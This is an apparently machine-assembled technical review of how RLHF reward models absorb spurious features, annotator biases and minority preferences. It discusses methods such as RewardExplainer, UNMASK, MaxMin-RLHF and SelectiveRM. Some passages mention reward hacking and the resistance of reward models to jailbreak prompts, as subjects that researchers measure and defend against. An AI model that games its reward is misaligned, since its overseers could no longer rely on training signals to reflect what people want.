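If a list of biases omits flattery, flattery stays in the reward. The risk with a list of qualities is that it omits a good one, such as courtesy. Crome then creates no examples that reward courtesy, and the ties with unrelated questions push the reward model to ignore it. The language model's preferences also affect the result, since it chooses the qualities on the list and writes the better and worse versions.

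### Finding features first and judging them afterwards

Reviewing a list is easier than writing one, so another approach is to have a program find features and ask people only to judge each one. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. It tests each explanation by adding the behavior described to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring response's score rises and the higher-scoring response's score falls. For one reward model, training the explainer to prefer explanations that pass raised the share passing both tests from 32% to 48%.

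These tests show what the reward model rewards, but they should flag accuracy as readily as flattery. He and colleagues therefore keep only behaviors that "appear unrelated to substantive response quality" as candidate biases. They add each of these to responses that people rejected, check that the preferred response is still better, and retrain the reward model on the new pairs. This made reward models more resistant to hacking while largely preserving their general accuracy. The method needs no list of biases in advance, but filtering the behaviors requires the same judgment as writing a list. The explainer's training data also included two datasets that the researchers chose because they cover reward hacking.

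*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches the data instead of the reward model. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The method keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label and tests them again on held-out data. For text classifiers, it also edits each pattern out of some examples to see whether the predictions change.

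The search can find features that people would otherwise have to label by hand. In a dataset of online comments where mentions of certain groups correlated with toxicity, UNMASK found terms for six of the eight groups that earlier researchers had labeled. Retraining a classifier with the patterns it found gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand labels.

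Ravuru and Srivastava then ran the search on RewardBench 2, without testing any particular reward model. The search found associations with length, formatting and an instructional opening. On the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high when a response contained one. Every response with an apologetic refusal had the same label.

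Ravuru and Srivastava call a correlation spurious if knowing the feature changes the probability of a label. Any useful genuine feature also fits that definition. When someone asks how to poison a neighbor, refusing is the right response, though the apology may be only style. The odds ratio can't separate the refusal from the apology, and a developer who removed the whole pattern could make the reward model less safe. CARP's exception for refusals depended on the same human judgment.

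Testing whether a model relies on a pattern doesn't show whether the pattern is spurious. On movie reviews, UNMASK found patterns that predicted whether a review was positive, but removing them while keeping the review's meaning barely changed the classifier's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, since words of praise are part of what the classifier should detect. But a safety reward model should depend on whether a response refuses, and the test would count that dependence as exploiting a shortcut.

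### What each method asks for and can reach

| Method | What it needs | Unnamed biases it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Judgments that two responses are equally good | Those that vary between tied responses | Keeps biases that affect the judgment of equality |
| ReCouPLe | A reason for each choice | Those unrelated to the stated reasons | Keeps biases that resemble a stated reason |
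| Crome | A list of genuine qualities | Those that appeal under any prompt | Can neglect qualities missing from the list |
| RewardExplainer | A verdict on each discovered behavior | Those that a language model can describe and edit | A wrong verdict removes a genuine feature |
| UNMASK | A verdict on each discovered pattern | Those that a short program can detect | Misses biases that depend on meaning |

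These methods would handle praise tailored to the user's plan differently. UNMASK would probably miss it, because no short program can recognize every way of praising a plan for, say, a bicycle bakery. RewardExplainer could describe it, and a reviewer would probably reject it as spurious. Crome's use of unrelated questions wouldn't catch it, and neither does RRM's. Tie training could reduce its weight if some tied responses differed in how much they praised the user and the judges weren't swayed by the praise.

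Verdicts on whether a feature is spurious take less human time than the other judgments, because one verdict can cover thousands of responses. But it also covers responses it doesn't fit. If a reviewer declares length spurious, the verdict applies to legal memos as well as casual questions, whereas a judge comparing two memos can decide that the longer one is better and not mark them as tied.

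## Whether an annotator's bias is an error or a preference

Even if developers knew exactly which features cause annotators' choices, and how strongly, they would still have to decide which of those features the reward should include. One annotator picks a longer answer because he wants the detail. Another picks it because she takes its length as a sign of care, and she would change her mind if she learned that half of it was padding. Length causes both choices, but only the first annotator endorses its influence.

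### Rewards and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behavior alone can't settle whether a person's bias is an error or a preference. It divides a person into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's mistakes. Together these produce the behavior π, so p(R) = π.

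Their Theorem 1 states that for any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the policy π already covers what the person would do in every situation.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They then give three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any behavior:

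- The reward is zero for everything, and the planner ignores it and simply produces the behavior.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits the behavior. A short program can compute the behavior from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward, so the behavior is at most slightly more complex than the simplest such pair. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from the behavior.

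A sensible pair (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), that is about as simple. The planner −p treats any reward the way p treats its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R). A person who wants the reverse of everything and reliably fails to get it therefore behaves the same way. The paper illustrates an opposite reward with a poker hand in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win.

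### Two annotators with the same labels

Suppose an annotator always picks the response with the larger sum of information and half its length, with both measured on some suitable scale. At least five explanations are consistent with these choices.

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Information and, half as much, length | Judges both correctly and picks the better response |
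| Information only | Mistakes length for information |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| To give exactly these labels | Does so |
| As little information as possible | Mistakes length for information, then picks the response they want less |

Nobody would take the last three seriously, but the other two are the sides of the dispute over length. An annotator who wants length and judges it well gives the same labels as one who wants information but is swayed by length. The padding experiment described earlier doesn't distinguish them either, because padding shifts both annotators' labels equally.

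Ordinary reward-model training implicitly treats an annotator's consistent bias as a preference. The Bradley–Terry formula is itself a planner in which people choose what they want except for random slips, so any steady influence on their choices counts as part of what they want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same starting point in economics and machine learning, which both infer preferences by assuming that people maximize an expected reward, with random shocks that make their behavior look probabilistic.

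Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. It concerns what people want, or what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it, and developers can't infer it from observed behavior. If they drop the normative assumption in Bradley–Terry, they have to replace it with another.

### How far the result carries over

Theorem 1 carries over to annotation completely, since a planner can ignore the reward in any task. The results about simplicity need more care.

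Simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair of planner and reward, and every other pair takes pages of code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or negating a reward, have short programs. This seems fair, but they don't give a general definition of a reasonable language, and they leave the meaning of "short" to intuition.

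They also only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that a sensible pair must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on people's estimates) seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that cultures differ over what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating wants from errors.

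A NeurIPS referee for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, and complained that the results relied on a constant that could be large. After reading the authors' response, the referee found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. Another referee objected that the paper made strong claims about people without any experiments on them.

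The conjecture could still be false. If people's brains contain something like a reward and a flawed planner, describing those two parts may be the shortest way to describe their behavior. The degenerate pairs, which include the whole behavior, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. But a simplicity prior would favor the sensible pair only slightly, and the opposite of that pair would still be about as simple.

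The conjecture matters less for annotation than it seems. Developers can dismiss the absurd accounts by assuming that people usually choose what they want, which hardly anyone would dispute. But that assumption doesn't settle whether annotators want longer responses or favor them by mistake. If it is a mistake, choosing the simpler account tends to give the wrong answer, because "wants length" needs no description of a mistake and is therefore probably simpler. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a follow-up to the paper, argues that full rationality will always be a simpler explanation than a realistic mix of preferences and biases.

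Its example is a chocolate auction. One bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30. A second values milk at €30 and dark at €40, but bids €10 more for anything described as "sweet" and €10 less for anything described as "sour". If the auctioneer calls the milk chocolate sweet and the dark chocolate sour, they make identical bids. Changing the descriptions would reveal the second bidder's bias only to an observer who already assumes that a word shouldn't change what chocolate is worth. An observer without that assumption could conclude that the second bidder simply enjoys chocolate more when someone calls it sweet.

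### People's judgments of one another's errors

People often agree on what is an error and what is a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. An algorithm could borrow these assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare these assumptions to labeled examples, without which an algorithm can't learn human values. They add that programmers may supply such labels without noticing when they "correct obvious errors".

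How many labels it would take is an open question. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic case in which a few examples are enough, because they let an algorithm properly use everything people have written about biases. In the pessimistic case, the brain uses much the same machinery for biases and preferences, and a few examples don't show where the boundary between them is. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories themselves would be poorly defined.

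Other people's verdicts can also conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some people in the second study changed their minds after hearing an argument.

It is easier to agree on the narrower question of what shouldn't affect a choice. *Normative assumptions*, another follow-up post, describes rationality as mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter. Preferring cereal in the morning and curry at lunch isn't irrational, but changing one's choice for an irrelevant reason is. Tie training, described in the previous section, relies on judgments of this kind. A judge who calls a padded answer and a concise one equally good is making a normative assumption that the padding shouldn't matter for that pair of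 responses.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. *Anchoring vs taste* imagines someone who would pay £1 or £3 for a chocolate bar. In one scenario, the price depends on whether a wheel of fortune has just landed on £0.01 or £100. In the other, it depends on whether the bar contains nuts. To an observer, the wheel and the nuts have the same effect. But one part of the person's mind lists the considerations that matter and another part sets the price, and the list includes nuts but not the wheel, even though the wheel still affects the price.

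The post then assumes that anything missing from the list isn't part of what the person wants. This makes the wheel's influence a bias and the taste for nuts a preference. If an agent listed the wheel and left out the nuts, the same assumption would reverse these labels, even though the agent would pay the same prices.

The nearest equivalent for annotators is to ask them for their reasons and check whether length affects their choices even when they don't mention it. As with ReCouPLe, the stated reasons may be wrong.

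### Measured and modeled errors

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and change their answers when the wording changes. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

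This is good evidence that unreliable judgments can change what a reward model learns. It is weaker evidence about biases such as the one towards length, because consistency tests catch only judgments that vary, and an annotator who is always swayed by length passes them all. The tests also work only if a genuine preference stays the same when the time, order or wording changes, so somebody has to decide which changes are irrelevant.

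Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a different kind of error, in which annotators' judgments shift with their state of mind. They suggest that prolonged strain, such as from reading about violence or self-harm, may lead annotators to favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such a response by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ.

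With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a 50% chance that the validating response is preferred becomes 53%. A reward model that fits this probability exactly scores that response 0.12 points higher. If the penalty for policy drift has a weight of 0.1, the best policy's odds of giving that response over the other grow by a factor of about 3.3. More annotators wouldn't remove the shift, because it pushes their labels in the same direction.

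These figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk model rater-state bias but do not measure it, and they say its size in real systems is unknown. The reports of strain they cite come mainly from content moderation, with little direct evidence from preference ranking. They propose an audit that would compare how models respond to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. Their planned pilot would test whether the measures work, but not whether annotators' states caused any difference. Testing that would require records of individual annotators or a controlled experiment.

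Even if measurements showed that annotators judge differently when distressed, that wouldn't show that their distressed judgments were errors. A distressed annotator may be too upset to notice bad advice, or may understand better than a calm one what a distressed user needs. Calling the shift an error assumes that calm judgments should count for more.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct such errors. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a label, and training multiplies the difference in reward by

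β = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ sets how much suspicion it takes to discount a label and k sets how sharply the discount increases. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02, so it has almost no influence.

The researchers simulated annotators who gave three biased labels for every sound one. They report that their method made the trained model less likely to choose biased answers, without harming its performance on unrelated tasks. But the questions came from tests for known biases. In one example, people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Logic shows that this judgment is wrong, but no comparable standard determines how long an answer should be.

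The method also needed labels, which are literally normative assumptions. On the larger dataset, the language model judged some kinds of bias backwards, so the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each kind to find out which judgments to reverse.

Leaving errors in the reward can harm people. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos to people who have both preferences and irrational weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system that used both to get videos watched to the end succeeded about 77% of the time, but left people worse off than if they had done something else (−2.4 on a scale where the alternative scores 0). A system that used only preferences succeeded about 46% of the time and left people better off (+3). Gorman and Armstrong stipulated which features were weaknesses, information that preference data don't contain.

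### Evidence that could separate error from preference

Developers can collect evidence that bears on whether annotators endorse an influence, but each kind counts only under an assumption.

| Evidence that length misled annotators | Normative assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| Its influence shrinks when they have more time or help with checking facts | Better-informed choices are closer to what people want |
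| They change their choices after learning that length swayed them | Views on reflection outrank first impressions |
| It affects their choices but never appears among their reasons | People don't want what they don't consider |
| Other people call the choices mistakes | People share standards for what counts as an error |

Suppose annotators choose a padded answer 70% of the time when they have one minute, and 50% of the time when they have ten minutes and a fact-checking tool. The natural conclusion is that length misled them. The theorem guarantees that the choices can also fit an account in which annotators like length and the tool distracted them from it, but few people would accept that account, especially if the annotators said that the padding had fooled them. However, if lawyers still chose the longer version of a memo after an hour with both versions, they would probably want the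 length.

Developers can compare quick and careful choices without specifying length as a bias. They could collect a smaller set of careful judgments and train the reward model to follow them wherever they conflict with quick ones. This would weaken any bias that careful judgment removes, including ones nobody has thought of. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of and treating the differences as clues to bias. The commenter expects this to reduce the number of labels needed, though not to zero. Neither comparison can expose a bias that affects both sides equally.

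Reflection is also less stable than it appears in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. An annotator who had no view about length before seeing two answers may reach one conclusion after discussing clarity and another after discussing completeness. There may then be no earlier preference that the label could misrepresent, and developers would have to decide which discussion should count.

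## What happens to preferences held by few annotators

A few annotators may hold a preference that the others don't share and still endorse it after reflection. Developers then also have to settle whether the pattern in these annotators' choices is noise or a preference.

### Ten annotators who use screen readers

Suppose 100 annotators each compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only in format. In each pair, one answer is a plain list and the other is a table drawn with dashes and vertical bars. Screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, turn the table into gibberish. Ten annotators use screen readers and choose the list 95% of the time. The other 90 are indifferent and choose it half the time.

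If developers pool all the choices, the list wins 54.5% of them (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50%). A reward model that fits this share scores lists ln(0.545/0.455), or 0.18 points, above tables. A model fit only to the ten annotators' choices would score them 2.94 points above. With a drift penalty of weight 0.1, the 0.18-point lead still multiplies the policy's odds of writing a list by about six, but any competing feature worth more than 0.18 points outweighs it.

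Keeping only the features that every annotator uses, as in the theorem by Ng and colleagues, reduces the lead to zero because 90 annotators don't use this feature. The information bottleneck would probably discard it too, just as it discards weak preferences that many people share.

Developers might also remove annotators who disagree with the majority. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), developers have to decide whether to drop annotators who give too many unexpected responses. Suppose they drop anyone whose rate of choosing lists is more than 20 points from the overall average. Over 100 pairs, an indifferent annotator's rate will almost always be between 35% and 65%, so the 90 indifferent annotators stay. The other ten are about 40 points from the average, so developers would drop all of them.

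The table shows how the lead for lists under this rule and two others depends on how often the 90 choose lists. In the last row, three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair and developers keep the majority verdict.

| Treatment | The 90 choose lists 50% of the time | 48% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all choices | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.18 |
| Drop annotators far from the average | 0 | −0.08 | −0.41 |
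| Majority of three | 0.27 | 0.16 | −0.27 |

Dropping the ten annotators who prefer lists erases their preference if everyone else is indifferent, and reverses it if the others lean even slightly towards tables. Majority voting exaggerates whichever preference is ahead in the whole pool, so it helps the ten when the others split roughly evenly and hurts them when the others choose lists less than 45% of the time.

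### What pooling does

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity. Their Theorem 3.1 states that ordinary reward-model training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

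Borda count can disagree with a majority vote. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a table to a list and a list to a paragraph. The other 40% use screen readers and prefer a list to a paragraph and a paragraph to a table. The table beats each alternative 60% of the time. The list beats the table 40% of the time and always beats the paragraph, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the list first, although most annotators prefer the table. If the comparisons didn't include the paragraph, it would rank the table first. Whether the reward model ranks a minority's favorite first can thus depend on which other responses developers include. If only 10% of annotators used screen readers, the table would come first with or without the paragraph.

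Pooling also gives too little weight to strong preferences. In the original example, even if the ten annotators chose lists every time, lists would win only 55% of the pooled choices, for a lead of 0.20. The lead can't go higher than that, no matter how badly the ten need lists.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. The developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose this information is worth 10 units to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and inconveniences everyone else by 1 unit. Its average value across all users is 1.2 units, but 80% of users choose to leave it out, so the reward model learns to penalize it.

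Pooling does rank responses by their average value to annotators if individual differences behave like random noise. Theorem 3.2 requires this noise to be independent across responses and to have the same distribution for every response, along with a mild condition on its shape. Screen readers break the same-distribution requirement, because they affect the value of tables much more than the value of lists. By Theorem 3.4, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because comparisons show which response someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more.

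### When one reward serves different groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, calculate a minimum for how far the pooled reward must be from the reward that fits a particular group. Their Lemma 1 states that

distance ≥ ε(1 − η)/(4D)

The distance is between the two sets of feature weights, η is the group's share of the population, and D is an upper limit on the size of a response's features. With two groups, ε is how much the groups' choice probabilities differ. With more groups, ε is how much more distinctive this group is than the others, and the result applies only if it is positive. The lemma also assumes Bradley–Terry choices, unlimited data and a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features.

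For the ten screen-reader users, ε is 0.45, η is 0.1 and D can be 1, so the distance must be at least 0.10. The actual distance is 2.76, so the bound holds but is very loose. By Theorem 1, a policy trained on the pooled reward also falls short of the group's own best policy, and the guaranteed shortfall is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for a single reward. However, it concerns the reward that pooling produces and doesn't rule out one policy that serves everyone. Always writing lists would suit all 100 annotators in the example. Their own method also trains a single policy:

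1. Start with several reward models, and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' choices, then repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Train one policy, at each step raising the reward of whichever group it currently serves worst.

In a test of this, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, an ordinary reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A policy trained on the reward model from the unequal groups beat the starting model in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards but only 45.1% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60.0%.

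The method assigned every annotator to the right group after four rounds. But that test used two groups of equal size, and identifying a group of ten among 100 annotators is harder.

### Whose preferences reward models miss

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a population where 60% want direct answers and 40% want nuance and caveats. Policy training amplifies this split, as it did for length. With a drift penalty of weight 0.1, a policy that starts out giving both kinds of answer equally often ends up giving the direct one about 98% of the time. The harm also adds up for a person who is in the minority on formality, detail and style at once.

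Recent measurements confirm that reward models are less accurate for users with rare preferences than for users with common ones. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP. GPO and P-RLHF are personalized reward models, which use information about each user. Reweighting is a simpler remedy for the imbalance between groups.

| Method | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
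|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 87.9% | 56.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| GPO | 88.8% | 34.0% | 78.2% | 33.7% |
| P-RLHF | 89.3% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Reweighting | 90.1% | 73.3% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

Personalization alone isn't enough, since GPO did worse than the ordinary model for the Personal-LLM minority. Zhao and colleagues explain that common preferences still dominate the training data. Their method, PAFO, trains a specialist reward model for each group and then trains a single model to imitate the right specialist for each comparison. PAFO did only slightly better than reweighting for minorities, but it avoided most of the performance loss that reweighting caused for the DSP majority.

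These minorities are defined by how rare their preferences are, so the results don't show who loses out. Demographic tests can miss the problem too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) studies seven reward models, and its test of social stereotypes covers people with blindness or low vision. A reward model could avoid stereotypes about blind people and still favor tables that their screen readers can't handle.

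### Treating disagreement as noise

Other researchers want to reduce the influence of unusual labels. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) study image generators, which developers can train directly on people's choices between images. They divide minority labels into errors, such as a lazy annotator's, and "valid but niche preferences". For one pair of images in a public dataset, 18 of the 25 people they asked preferred the image recorded as the loser.

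Their method, Adaptive-DPO, gives both kinds of minority label less weight. It compares several versions of the model saved during training and calculates

weight = 1/(1 + k × c × s)

Here c is how strongly the versions disagree with the recorded choice on average, s is how much their predictions vary, and k is a setting. If k is 10 and c × s is 0.5, the label keeps a sixth of its usual weight. The method also pushes the model toward more confident predictions on labels that look typical. Zhang and colleagues say the aim is to identify which label better matches the general public's view.

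The Adaptive-DPO experiments simulated minority labels by reversing 20% of the choices at random. This lowered an ordinarily trained model's score from 0.16 to 0.00 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of image quality. The model scored −0.15 before any preference training, so the reversals removed about half the benefit of training. Adaptive-DPO scored 0.43 on the original data and 0.34 on the altered data. In a rival method, four automatic scorers and the original annotator voted on each label, so any three scorers could overturn the human choice. That method scored 0.32.

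This is good evidence that the method resists random errors, but it provides little evidence about niche preferences, because reversing labels at random doesn't produce a group with consistent tastes, as Zhang and colleagues recognize. The automatic scores also measure general appeal, so they wouldn't show a loss to people with unusual tastes.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* and exclude suspicious labels. They first used Cleanlab, a program that flags probable labeling errors, to estimate the noise in five datasets.

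| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

Some of this "noise" may be legitimate disagreement. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged which response was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half, so similar responses can deserve opposite labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in people's judgments the responses themselves could explain. One version of their method gave 89% for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two combined.

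Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions. Matching label i to the prediction for example j has the cost

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

The first term measures how much the two examples differ in meaning, and the second how much the label differs from the prediction. Optimal transport finds the matching with the smallest total difference. SelectiveRM has to match only a fraction of the labels, equal to one minus the estimated noise, and the reward model isn't trained on the rest. If similar examples have opposite labels, matching the less common labels adds more to the total, so they tend to be left out.

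The researchers tested this by reversing labels in the three datasets with the least estimated noise. On all three, SelectiveRM had a lower squared error than ordinary training and 15 other noise-reduction methods. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its error was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training. Policies trained on its rewards also scored higher on three safety tests, although one score rose only from 0.727 to 0.745.

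SelectiveRM assumes that responses with similar meanings deserve similar rewards. A list and a table with the same content have nearly the same meaning, but for someone with a screen reader, the list is useful and the table isn't. If the other annotators rated tables highly, the ten screen reader users' low ratings would contradict the ratings of similar examples. An estimated noise rate of 10% would allow SelectiveRM to exclude nearly all of those low ratings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern, but it's also a problem if a genuine minority preference looks like noise.

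### Careless and dishonest annotators

The case for filtering is that some annotators are careless or dishonest. Suppose careful annotators choose the more accurate response 75% of the time, which gives that response a lead of 1.10 points. If ten of 100 annotators click at random, the lead falls to 0.97. If those ten instead deliberately choose the less accurate response 95% of the time, it falls to 0.75.

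Dishonest annotators can do more damage where everyone else is indifferent. Suppose a company pays ten annotators to favor answers that mention its product, and they do so 95% of the time. Such answers win 54.5% of the pooled choices, the same share that lists won. The pattern of choices doesn't distinguish the paid annotators from the screen-reader users. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can also give honest annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

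Disagreement with the majority is a poor test of whether an annotator is careless. When nearly everyone else prefers one response, an annotator who clicks at random disagrees about half the time, while one who firmly prefers the other response disagrees almost every time. A filter that removes the most frequent dissenters will therefore remove the annotator with the firm preference before the careless one.

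A better test is to show annotators the same pair twice. The ten screen-reader users would repeat their choice between a list and a table about 90% of the time, and a random clicker only half the time. But the 90 indifferent annotators would also repeat their choice only half the time on these pairs, so the test should use pairs that differ in something everyone cares about. This test, like any consistency test, wouldn't catch the paid annotators.

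Coyne argues that how to treat disagreement among annotators depends on their role. Checking whether they agree makes sense if they are standing in for the developers or providing evidence about facts. It doesn't make sense if they are providing evidence about what the population wants, or have authority to decide on its behalf, because people can legitimately differ. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and handling each according to the annotators' role. Developers could then use factual questions with known answers to remove careless annotators, without penalizing anyone for their choice of format.

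Majority rule can still be fair when annotators have authority. Coyne notes that it is more appealing when people vote on many issues, because those who lose on one may win on another. Screen-reader users would have little reason to accept majority rule if they lost every vote that affected whether they could read the answer.

### What the alternatives need to know

Developers can also try to preserve minority preferences instead of filtering or averaging them. Most methods for this need information that ordinary preference data lacks.

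| Approach | Needed for training | Needed when scoring responses for a user |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which annotator made each choice, and the number of groups | Nothing about the user |
| PAFO | Each user's group, identity and history | The user's identity and history |
| Reward that depends on the user's goal | The goal behind each choice | The user's goal |
| Distributional preference learning | Nothing about annotators | Nothing about the user |

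MaxMin-RLHF doesn't require labels showing which group each annotator belongs to, but it also has no way to determine whether a group deserves protection. It could put the paid annotators in a group of their own. If the policy rarely mentioned their product, they would be the group it served worst, and training would push the policy toward their preferences.

A reward that depends on the user's goal can favor lists for the ten annotators and tables for everyone else. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest learning people's goals from their stated reasons, demographic information or past interactions. The data must also include every kind of user judging every kind of prompt. If screen-reader users only ever judged answers about travel, the model might not learn that they also need lists in answers about tax. In the simulation with helpfulness and harmlessness described earlier, Kobalczyk and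 van der Schaar gave each goal its own output and discouraged the shared part of the model from encoding the goal. This improved accuracy on mismatched prompts, as long as the training data contained some of them.

Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, needs no information about annotators. Like the variance-aware reward models described earlier, it gives each response a range of scores to represent disagreement. To be cautious, developers can then judge each response by the low end of its range.

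The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1% of cases, and the cautious version of their method did so in 13.4%. The cautious version was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. It handles jailbreaks better because a harmful answer does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its scores vary widely.

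It could have the opposite effect on the screen-reader users. Comparisons between lists and tables show that people disagree, but not which format causes the disagreement. Caution favors lists if the model attributes the disagreement to tables, because ten people can't use them, but it favors tables if the model attributes the disagreement to lists, because those ten value them far more than everyone else does.

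## What happens to features that are partly genuine

Even if all annotators had the same tastes and stood by every choice, developers would struggle to classify length as genuine or spurious. An answer can be long because it contains more information or because it is padded. Headings help a reader find a step in a manual but only decorate a two-line reply. Agreeing with a user is correct when the user is right and may be flattery when the user is wrong. Researchers therefore disagree about whether features can be divided into genuine and spurious ones.

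### Removing all of a mixed feature

Suppose a response's length L is the sum of its information I and its padding W, which are independent and have the same variance. Users want information and don't mind padding, so the right reward is I. This reward's correlation with length is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

A method that requires the reward to be uncorrelated with length therefore rules out the right reward. The best weighted sum of I and W that it allows is proportional to I − W. This sum tracks information no better than a word count does, since both have a correlation of 0.71 with I.

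I − W equals 2I − L, so it ranks responses of equal length perfectly, but it can misrank responses of different lengths. If one response has two more units of information and three more units of padding than another, it scores one point lower, even though users would prefer it.

Now suppose a reward model scores I + bW, where b is the weight it puts on padding. Subtracting b × L leaves (1 − b) × I, which ranks responses correctly if b is less than 1. Removing all correlation with length requires subtracting a larger amount, (1 + b)/2 × L.

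| Weight on padding (b) | Correlation with information before correction | After removing all correlation with length | Share of that correction that gives the right ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 89% |

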